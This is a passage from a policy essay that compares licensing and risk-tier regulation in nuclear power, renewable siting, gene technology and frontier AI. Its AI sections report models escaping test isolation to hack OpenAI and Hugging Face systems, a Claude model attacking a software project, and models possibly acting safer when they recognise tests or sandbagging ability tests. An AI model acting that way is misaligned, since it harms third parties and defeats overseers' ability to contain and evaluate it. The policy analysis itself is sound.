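The NRC dropped some of its harsher proposals. It had wanted to require groups to have a lawyer, arguing that non-lawyers often misunderstood its procedures, but the final rule still allows groups to appear without one. Even so, the shorter windows favour organisations with staff lawyers and engineers. A residents' group may struggle to read a technical application and find an expert within 30 days.

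The NRC has also changed the hearings it must hold even when nobody objects. Congress introduced them in 1957, when nuclear power was unproven and the same agency both promoted and regulated it. In recent decades the NRC used them to check its staff's finished review, and the public could not take part. The Federal Register's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) moves them to about 30 days after the agency accepts a complete application, and turns them into meetings, held near the site, where the public can speak.

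Residents gain a chance to raise problems while the staff can still investigate them. But they have to speak before the staff have published any findings, and the commissioners no longer formally check those findings in every case. The NRC considers the check unnecessary because its staff have decades of experience and consult the commissioners on significant issues. That is a reasonable argument for an established agency, but a new AI regulator would have little experience and therefore more reason to keep a second check on its examiners, especially if the government was also promoting the industry.

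### New York's wind and solar permits

New York offers a rough before-and-after comparison because it changed how it approves large wind and solar farms. Under Article 10, a state law from 2011, a siting board judged each project after a trial-type proceeding. Most of the board's members were state officials, but two seats were for local residents. The law firm Troutman (2021) says the process was widely considered too complex and burdensome.

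In 2020 New York's legislature passed section 94-c, which created an Office of Renewable Energy Siting. The law required the office to write uniform standards within a year for the problems common to each type of facility. The office finished the standards in March 2021, and they cover matters such as noise and the distance between turbines and houses. The office still issues a permit for each project and can add conditions for a particular site, but objectors get a trial-type hearing only if they raise a substantive and significant issue.

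The office has to decide within a year of receiving a complete application, or within six months if the site is, for example, a landfill or an old factory. If it misses the deadline, the developer gets the permit automatically. A 2024 New York law kept these deadlines and also made the office responsible for major power lines.

The state comptroller later audited 15 projects, 14 of them solar. The siting office had approved 14 of the 15, an average of eight months after the application was complete, according to the National Law Review. But developers had needed about three years to go from first filing to complete application. The whole process took around 44 months, and the legal deadline applied only to the last eight.

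Measuring speed from a complete application, as this comparison has done so far, can therefore make a slow system look fast. Yonkers Times' *DiNapoli* reports that the auditors found applications often lacked documents. The automatic permit may also have contributed to the delays, since it gives officials a reason not to call an application complete until they have settled their main doubts. An AI agency with a strict deadline would have the same incentive. For a model with downloadable weights, an automatic approval would also be irreversible.

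It is hard to tell how much the uniform standards helped. Article 10 already required a decision within a year of a complete application, although the board could extend the deadline. The state also set up a specialised office and, in 2019, adopted ambitious climate targets that gave officials more reason to approve projects. Developers could also move unfinished Article 10 projects into the new process, as Alder Creek Solar's *Section 94-c Process for Renewable Energy Projects* explains. Some early permits may have come quickly because developers had already done much of the work under Article 10.

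The high approval rate could mean that developers who know the standards design projects to meet them. Weak projects may also have dropped out before their applications were complete. Fifteen cases are too few to separate these explanations.

Local governments lost influence. The residents' two seats disappeared. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office can set aside a local law that it finds unreasonably burdensome given the state's climate targets and the project's environmental benefits. The old siting board had a similar power. Copake and several other towns sued to overturn the new standards, and a state appeals court ruled against them in 2023. Their lawsuit shows that some local officials rejected the new method itself, before most of the projects had been decided.

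### Who turns up, and who accepts the result

Giving residents more influence would not necessarily mean giving it to typical residents. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick) used local meeting minutes to study who spoke about proposed housing. The speakers were demographically unrepresentative of their communities and overwhelmingly opposed to new construction. The study covered the Boston area, but *Doing Public Participation Better* (Lemar 2024) describes a predictable pattern in which participants tend to be older, well-off homeowners who oppose new housing more than the average resident does.

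Hearings on new housing are unrepresentative because neighbours know they will have to live with the noise and traffic, while most of the people who would move into the homes don't know it yet and may live in another town. Hearings on AI models would probably be unrepresentative too, but it is harder to predict which side would be overrepresented, since developers, their rivals and campaign groups would all attend.

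Hearings can also fail by giving residents no influence. The urban writer Jane Jacobs thought such forums were usually a sham that served governments and developers, according to Bond Case Briefs' *NIMBYs Dominate Local Zoning Meetings* (2018).

There is some evidence that real influence makes people more willing to accept a project. *Reconsidering barriers to wind power projects* (Firestone, Hoen and colleagues, 2018) analysed a survey of 1,705 people living within five miles of American wind farms. Those who thought the community had been able to influence the outcome tended to like their local wind farm more, and so did those who thought the developer had been open. These links remained after the researchers accounted for people's views of the turbines' noise and appearance.

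However, people who like a wind farm may remember the process more kindly, so the survey can't show whether their opinion of the process or of the wind farm came first. The randomised experiment with 181 online workers avoided this problem, but it involved no real project near the participants' homes. The two studies make it plausible, though far from certain, that having a real say increases acceptance. Neither is evidence that a hearing would help if officials had already made up their minds.

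### The data centre votes of November 2026

A ballot reaches many more residents than a hearing. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to CNBC's count, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won all but one. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

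Many of these votes set general rules. Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville, Piqua and three others banned all data centres. Votes elsewhere could be closer to case-by-case verdicts. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes zoning referendums on data centre sites and votes on agreements with developers in its count.

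Such measures are more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project, so the results don't show that nearly every American town would vote the same way. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. The people who turn up at hearings may be unrepresentative, but on this subject the wider public seems to agree with them.

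Voters worried about data centres' noise and their use of water, electricity and land. They would have had the same worries if the computers only stored bank records. A town's vote to accept or reject a data centre is not a judgement about any AI model. If the town rejects it, the developer can train the same model somewhere else, and residents can still use the model or be harmed by someone else's use of it. The operator of an approved data centre can install a new model a month later without altering the building.

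Officials holding a local hearing on the model itself would have trouble deciding whom to admit. For a nuclear plant, they can give standing to the people nearby because those people face more danger than everyone else. A model can harm or help people in any country, so almost anyone could claim to be affected, and people living near the developer's office or servers would have no stronger claim than others.

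An agency could choose representatives for the public, but the hearing would then resemble a citizens' panel. Without representatives, people would have to rely on their political power, as Justice Holmes said of measures that affect everyone. Both arrangements work better nationally or internationally than in one town.

Local votes can still affect AI development as a whole. If enough towns refuse data centres, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive, which could delay new models regardless of whether they read X-rays or write malware.

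## Gene technology: from single reviews to risk categories

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered questions common to many reactors by rule instead of in individual hearings. Regulators of gene technology have gone further by letting whole categories of experiments and plants skip individual review. American regulators did this with gene therapy trials, which a public committee once examined one by one. The European Union will soon do it with some gene-edited crops.

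### Containment levels after Asilomar

In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. They proposed sorting experiments by risk, setting precautions for each type, and postponing some work until researchers knew more. The NIH, which funds much of American medical research, based its 1976 guidelines largely on this plan, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014). The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists, ethicists and other non-scientists, drafted the guidelines.

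The guidelines set four containment levels, from P1, which required little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, which required a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Researchers looked up the level for their planned experiment, and a biosafety committee at their own institution checked the laboratory. Some AI developers have since modelled their capability tiers on biosafety levels.

The NIH had very little experience of the experiments when it wrote these categories. It could write them anyway because it postponed the most worrying work altogether and could relax the other requirements later. By 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, and the committee's original job was winding down.

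Later versions of the guidelines sorted experiments into categories and required individual decisions for only a few. NIH's *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018) describes the version in force that year, which had six categories that differed mainly in who had to approve an experiment. Some experiments were exempt, and for others researchers only had to notify their local committee when they started. But a researcher who wanted to make a microbe resistant to a drug, in a way that might make a disease harder to control, needed local approval, 15 days of public comment, a review by the national committee and permission from NIH's director.

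### Reviewing gene therapy trials one at a time

As its laboratory work declined, the committee took on gene transfer, in which doctors insert genes into patients. In 1985, well before anyone submitted a trial for review, a subcommittee published guidance with more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer. The committee therefore had shared rules of evidence for its verdicts from the start, while drug regulators took decades to develop theirs.

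The committee was slow to approve its first trial, even though the foreign gene was only a marker that let researchers track cells. In *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, one of the researchers recalls that the committee's first vote was split and that in October 1988 the NIH's director asked for unanimity. The committee approved the trial that December by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued, arguing that the review had been inadequate, and the team did not treat its first patient until May 1989. The Institute of Medicine blames part of the delay on the researchers, who were reluctant to hand over safety data because they feared doing so would hurt their chances of publishing.

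Researchers could also try to avoid the committee by going abroad. In 1980 it emerged that an American had done so, running an unsuccessful gene transfer experiment in Italy and Israel. The NIH had no power over research in those countries, but it barred the researcher from its funding.

Trials multiplied in the early 1990s, and many were similar. The FDA, local ethics boards and local biosafety committees also examined them. In 1996 the NIH proposed abolishing the national committee. The public objected, so the NIH kept it as an adviser that could no longer approve or block a trial. The committee publicly reviewed every trial in 1992, 37 percent in 2002 and 20 percent in 2012. By 2013 the NIH's database covered more than 1,000 trials.

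Researchers whose trials the committee selected had to answer written questions and then wait for one of its four meetings a year. The Institute of Medicine reports that Scharschmidt and Lo examined 53 public reviews from December 2000 to June 2004 to find out what this achieved. Committee members most often questioned the choice of patients, particularly whether a trial should exclude those at greater risk of harm. They also questioned how quickly doses would rise and how researchers would measure safety. In a separate case, the committee recommended operating on patients in a Parkinson's disease trial while they were awake instead of under general anaesthesia.

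These corrections look useful. But Scharschmidt and Lo did not record how serious the problems were or compare gene therapy with other experimental treatments. A second group of experts might find as much to correct in any early trial, so the findings don't establish that gene therapy in particular needed a second review.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild inherited metabolic disease, volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that he had little to gain personally because diet and drugs controlled his disease. He died four days after the treatment.

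Investigators found that the researchers had conflicts of interest, had changed the trial without approval, had left information out of the consent documents and had not properly reported harmful side effects. The university's ethics board had too few resources, and the FDA had shared too little information with the NIH.

The death strengthened the case for special review, since the NIH had tried to abolish the committee three years earlier on the grounds that the field was maturing. But the committee had approved this trial in 1995, when it still had the power to refuse. Advance approval can't stop researchers from departing from the plan later, and an extra layer of review is of limited use if the reviewers don't tell each other about side effects.

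The reforms that followed dealt largely with what happens after approval. The FDA and the NIH adopted the same reporting forms and built a shared database so that reviewers could notice dangers that appeared only across several trials. An AI regulator would need a similar system whether it judged capabilities one at a time or sorted them into risk tiers, because it could not account for problems that nobody reported.

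### How the committee lost its last cases

The NIH later asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, whether the committee should continue to review individual trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014), part of a report released in December 2013, advised against it except in rare cases. A trial would normally need public review only if other bodies could not examine it adequately and it also met one of three criteria:

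- It used a gene, a carrier or a delivery method that nobody had tried in people.
- It relied on safety data from a new and unproven laboratory or animal model.
- Its method might have toxic effects that were not widely known.

The NIH's director could also select trials that raised serious social or ethical concerns. The institute tested the criteria on recent cases. One trial, in children with giant axonal neuropathy, a fatal nerve disease, would still have qualified because both the gene and the delivery method were new. The disease was also new to gene therapy and the patients were children, but neither fact would have been enough. The dispute had partly moved from whether a trial was safe to what counted as novel.

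The NIH adopted the recommendations in 2016. After that, the committee reviewed three of 275 trials, according to The Scientist's *The NIH Loosens Grip on Gene Therapy Trials*. The NIH treated the low number as a reason to stop giving gene therapy special oversight and ended the reviews in April 2019.

NIH (2019) records a good objection to this reasoning, which is that the committee's members might have reviewed more trials if given the opportunity. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* explains that under the 2016 system, local boards judged whether a trial warranted national review. The low number may therefore reflect the judgment of the people making referrals as much as the nature of the trials. But the Institute of Medicine had reason to take the choice away from the committee, since a body that selects its own cases can prolong its existence indefinitely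 by continuing to select them.

The change left more of the work to local boards, alongside the FDA. According to the Institute of Medicine, Silberman and Kahn found in 2011 that ethics boards sometimes made inconsistent recommendations about identical trials. The public could also no longer follow the reviews, because the FDA conducts them in private to protect trade secrets. Bioethics Today's *Sunset on the RAC* argues that without public awareness and support, early failures could have created political pressure to end gene therapy research entirely. The committee still exists under a new name, but it discusses emerging technologies in general instead of individual trials.

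### European votes on modified crops

The European Union still decides on genetically modified crops one at a time. A company applies, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives a scientific opinion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then proposes a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. To approve or reject it, they need a qualified majority, currently at least 55 percent of the states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

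An abstention helps neither side reach that majority, so a government can avoid taking a position. The member states have hardly ever reached a qualified majority for or against, so the Commission usually decides alone. In February 2014, for example, 19 of the 28 governments opposed letting farmers grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507, five supported it and four abstained. Under the voting weights of the time, the opponents still fell short of a qualified majority. The company had first applied 13 years earlier.

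This procedure gives every government a say but lets all of them deny responsibility for the outcome. The deadlock is poor evidence against case-by-case review, because it arises after EFSA has issued its scientific opinion, from a voting rule that the EU could change while keeping individual assessments.

### A category based on counting changes

Gene editing put more strain on this system. With it, breeders can make small changes at chosen points in a plant's DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that plants made with these newer methods fell under the rules for genetically modified organisms. But laboratories can't always tell an edited plant from one that mutated naturally, so inspectors couldn't reliably enforce those rules. This was one reason for the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new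 genomic techniques and their products* (2026).

The regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories. Category 1 plants are exempt from the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms, while category 2 plants still need an individual risk assessment and authorisation. Plants with genes from species they could not crossbreed with stay under the old rules.

| Type of change | Limit for category 1 |
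|---|---|
| Targeted insertion or replacement | At most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA |
| Targeted deletion | Any length |
| Targeted changes within one protein-coding sequence | At most three |
| DNA from the crop's own breeding pool | Any length, if continuous and if it doesn't interrupt an existing gene |
| All changes together | At most 20 per copy of the genome |

(The rule on interrupting a gene has an exception for combinations of DNA that already occur in the breeding pool.)

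Lawmakers based the criteria on the kinds and amounts of change that occur in nature or through conventional breeding. The number of changes allowed depends on how many copies of its genome a plant has. Barley has two copies and may carry up to 40 changes, while bread wheat has six and may carry up to 120.

Officials check only whether a plant meets the criteria and do not assess its risks. If a company applies before selling a product, EFSA has 30 working days to give its opinion and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision, about 12 weeks in total. The member states' committee only advises the Commission, so it cannot cause the deadlock that occurs with modified crops.

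Breeders may eventually get an answer in three months under the rule, but the rule itself will have taken five years to put into use. The European Commission proposed it in 2023, and Parliament gave its final approval on June 17, 2026. It entered into force in July 2026 but will apply only from July 17, 2028, according to the Commission, and edited plants remain under the old rules until then.

### Whether a count measures risk

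Counting edits measures how much of a plant's DNA has changed, not how dangerous the changes are. One edit might raise the level of a natural toxin, while 40 others do nothing noticeable. The limits also treat similar plants differently, since one with an invented sequence of 20 letters can qualify for category 1 but one with 21 can't. Breeders can cross two category 1 plants without another check, even if the offspring's combined edits exceed the limit.

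In 2023, France's food safety agency, ANSES, argued that the limits in an earlier version of the criteria lacked a sound scientific basis and took too little account of what the changes do to a plant. EFSA replied in 2024 that natural mutation and conventional breeding already produce plants with these types and numbers of changes, so the potential risks are similar.

EFSA's reply is fairly persuasive. Conventional breeders can also raise a plant's toxin levels by accident, and the EU does not require them to use the authorisation process for modified crops. If two plants have the same DNA, it makes little sense to assess only the edited one. Category 1 plants also remain subject to ordinary food and seed law. If an edit significantly changes a food's composition in a way that affects something such as its nutritional value, the food still needs a risk assessment under the EU's rules on novel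 foods.

But two plants can have a similar number of genetic changes and still differ in what those changes are. Someone editing a plant's genes can choose several changes that work together, a combination that chance might almost never produce. Lawmakers accepted that a count was not enough for some traits, and excluded from category 1 any plant designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however few edits it has. They did so partly because such plants can lead farmers to spray more or can harm pollinators.

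The Commission can amend the criteria without a new law, but it first has to publish a review of the evidence and show that the plants would remain equivalent to conventional ones. This procedure should make it easier to correct the numbers in the criteria than to replace them with a direct measure of harm.

The exemption also takes choices away from people who dislike the technology. Member states can ban the cultivation of category 2 plants on their territory, but they lose that power over category 1. Labels will be required on seed packets but not on food. Meunier (2026), a critic of the regulation, objects to this as well as to the lack of authorisation and risk assessment. Even if EFSA is right about the risks, the criteria don't address some consumers' other objections to gene editing.

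### Finding a baseline

American and European regulators both relaxed individual review after long experience. The NIH relied on its record of hundreds of gene therapy trials, while the EU relied heavily on experience with conventional breeding and asked whether edited plants were equivalent to conventionally bred ones.

An AI agency could copy the European approach by exempting any model that is no more capable than those already in use. It could start granting exemptions before it had reviewed many models itself, and most new models would probably qualify. However, people have eaten conventionally bred plants for generations, whereas the most capable AI models in use may be only a few months old. A new model that matches them could share a danger that nobody has discovered yet.

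The baseline could also drift. Suppose the agency allows for measurement error by exempting any model that scores no more than two points above the best one in use. Ten successive models could each qualify and together raise the score by 20 points without any review. The agency could prevent this by fixing the baseline to a particular set of models and moving it only after studying what happened when people used them.

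## Capability tiers for AI models

AI developers already sort their models by capability, much as the NIH sorted experiments by risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers that have published a policy for doing so. These policies are general rules, but each company writes its own, applies it to its own models and can rewrite it.

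### From a named harm to a release decision

OpenAI's treatment of Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026, illustrates the steps.

A developer starts by naming the harms it wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

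The developer then sets thresholds. OpenAI has two in each area, called High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

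No single test measures all that, so the developer picks proxy tests. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Testers should give the model good tools, plenty of time and several attempts, since an attacker would. If a model solves an exercise on 10 percent of attempts, it has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20).

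Testers also switch off or reduce the safeguards. Otherwise a model that refuses harmful requests would look harmless, even though someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals. But this step can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and Astra was not involved.

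Next, the developer places the model in a tier. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and began tightening its controls. After more testing, it announced on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. Assuming the higher tier while the evidence is unclear makes sense, because an unnecessary safeguard usually does much less harm than a missing one.

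A model's tier determines which safeguards it needs. At OpenAI, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. For Astra, the company isolated its test environments, strengthened protection of the weights and paused internal work that didn't meet the new standards. It also began monitoring all use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

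Finally, someone decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Each decision is about one model, so even a company with a table of capability tiers decides partly case by case.

### Capability, risk and computing power

OpenAI bases its thresholds on capability. Basing them on risk or on the computing power used in training, the alternatives described earlier, can lead to different results for the same model.

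Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, finds that it is very good at hacking, and lets only three vetted security firms use it. The model is above the EU's computing-power threshold and probably above any sensible capability threshold. It might still be below a risk threshold, since few people can misuse it. If the company then publishes the weights, the risk rises sharply, even though the model's training and abilities haven't changed.

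British nuclear regulators, like American aviation regulators, set limits on risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, the British regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The agreement let them define these thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities, and companies have mostly chosen capabilities. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the company is willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

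### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow roughly the same steps as OpenAI's framework but differ in their commitments.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds include | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; AI able to sabotage high-stakes work; automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
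| Main duty | Planned safeguards and published risk reports | Safeguards before release, and during development for Critical models | A documented safety case before broad release |
| Who decides | The company, with outside review of some risk reports | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| What allows a weaker rule | The company can revise its policy, and commits to its industry-wide recommendations only if rivals follow them | The company can revise its framework, or adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The company can revise its framework |

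The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, promised more than the current one. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

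This is a reasonable worry, but Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen. The original promise to pause also gave the company a strong incentive to finish its safeguards early. The new policy provides a weaker incentive because it relies partly on goals that Anthropic describes as public but not hard commitments.

OpenAI and Anthropic respond to rivals' conduct in almost opposite ways. OpenAI starts with its full requirements and may relax them if a competitor behaves badly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company first to confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic starts with its own plan and promises to do more if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Under either policy, one careless company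 can lower the standard that others follow, though Anthropic's basic plan would stay in place.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also depend less on fixed lists of safeguards. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This standard resembles a risk threshold but has no number. The flexibility lets developers adopt better safeguards as they invent them. But Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would like third parties to judge the arguments. Its preferred system therefore combines general thresholds with something close to case-by-case review, although one argument could cover a whole category of models.

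In the meantime, company insiders make the main decisions at all three developers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new capability levels but finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

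Insiders can also reorganise the staff who apply the rule. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three options for who assigns a model's tier. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but without an independent check. Regulators have more authority but tend to be slow and use coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies each model's tier using published tests, with similar standards in every country. Such a body would still need access to models before release, and developers have little reason to grant it to a strict examiner unless a law requires them to.

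### What the laws require

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of models above a threshold of 10^25 operations have extra duties. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Exceptions are decided case by case. A developer can argue that its model should be exempt despite being above the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities are high enough.

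Developers that sign a 2025 code of practice write their own frameworks, define tiers based mainly on capabilities, and state beforehand what would make a risk acceptable. They also promise not to release a model whose risks don't meet those criteria. Signing is voluntary, but developers that refuse have to show that they comply in some other way.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month because AI agents had escaped from their tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

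California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year.

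New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The legislature's original bill would also have banned developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version doesn't include this ban. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

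The California and New York laws mostly require a developer to publish and follow a rule it wrote itself. European law goes further because the European Commission can decide that a developer's safeguards are inadequate even if the developer followed its own framework. None of the three laws sets the level of hacking or biological skill at which a developer must hold back a model.

Ziosi and colleagues support California's approach as a first step because companies know the most about their models and a legislature that acts too early may lock in bad rules. They think the law will produce evidence for better rules later, and that government bodies can check what companies disclose. But the law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is harder to break than a promise to encrypt model weights.

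Some developers also use a separate document to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet baseline requirements in California and Europe, and only partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its policy. California may therefore be able to punish a developer for violating its compliance document but not for abandoning a more ambitious promise made elsewhere.

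### Weak tests and moving thresholds

A tier rule depends on tests, and models can quickly become too capable for a test to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a set of capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Once models solve nearly every exercise, the test can't distinguish a model that is strong at hacking from a much stronger one, and developers have to rely more on expert opinion until somebody builds a harder test.

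Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to draw out its full ability. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic (2026) records this in the policy's public changelog, along with its judgement that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Disclosing such mistakes is useful because outsiders could not otherwise have found them.

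Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a harder problem. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but more often said they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may have attacked less because they recognised the test. This problem mostly affects tests of how a model chooses to behave, but a model could also deliberately do badly on a test of ability.

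Developers have repeatedly revised their rules as models approached the thresholds. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model at that level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. In August 2026, after finding that Astra might reach the Critical level of its own framework, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

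Developers have good reasons to revise a rule at such moments, even though the timing looks suspicious. They learn most about a danger when a model is close to posing it. OpenAI's August changes added safeguards instead of removing them, and some of Anthropic's revisions only clarified ambiguous wording. Still, Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026, and outsiders can't plan around a rule that changes about once a month. A developer could reduce suspicion by letting an outside body approve any change that weakens a requirement, or by delaying such changes until after the next release.

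### Judgement inside a category

A threshold can look precise and still leave the important decision to somebody's judgement, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does. That threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

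Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two normal years of progress into one. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so their effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on other things, such as how many chips they have.

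Applying this threshold requires judging what progress would have been without AI's help and how much of the increase came from automation. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that such conclusions required more subjective assessments than it would like.

METR later tried to check Anthropic's progress from outside. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although that is still better than having only Anthropic's.

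OpenAI's thresholds are also vaguely worded. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and objects that it depends on a model automating attacks. AI could make human hackers far more productive before it replaced them. The critique also points out that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards against misuse work. Two honest committees could therefore agree that a model meets the High threshold but disagree about whether to release it.

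### What the "Critical" rating changed

In December 2025 Axios described Critical as the level at which OpenAI's models would be unsafe to release. Nine months later OpenAI rated Astra Critical but still released it, as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. The rating changed the conditions for release and how OpenAI handled the model internally. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

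The release complied with OpenAI's rule, which allows a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also made substantial internal changes. In the summer it paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. However, the Hugging Face incident happened at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much of this the rating caused.

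The UK AI Security Institute supplied independent evidence for the rating on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke through the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost a median of $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

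Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The institute says the results still support the Critical rating for both models.

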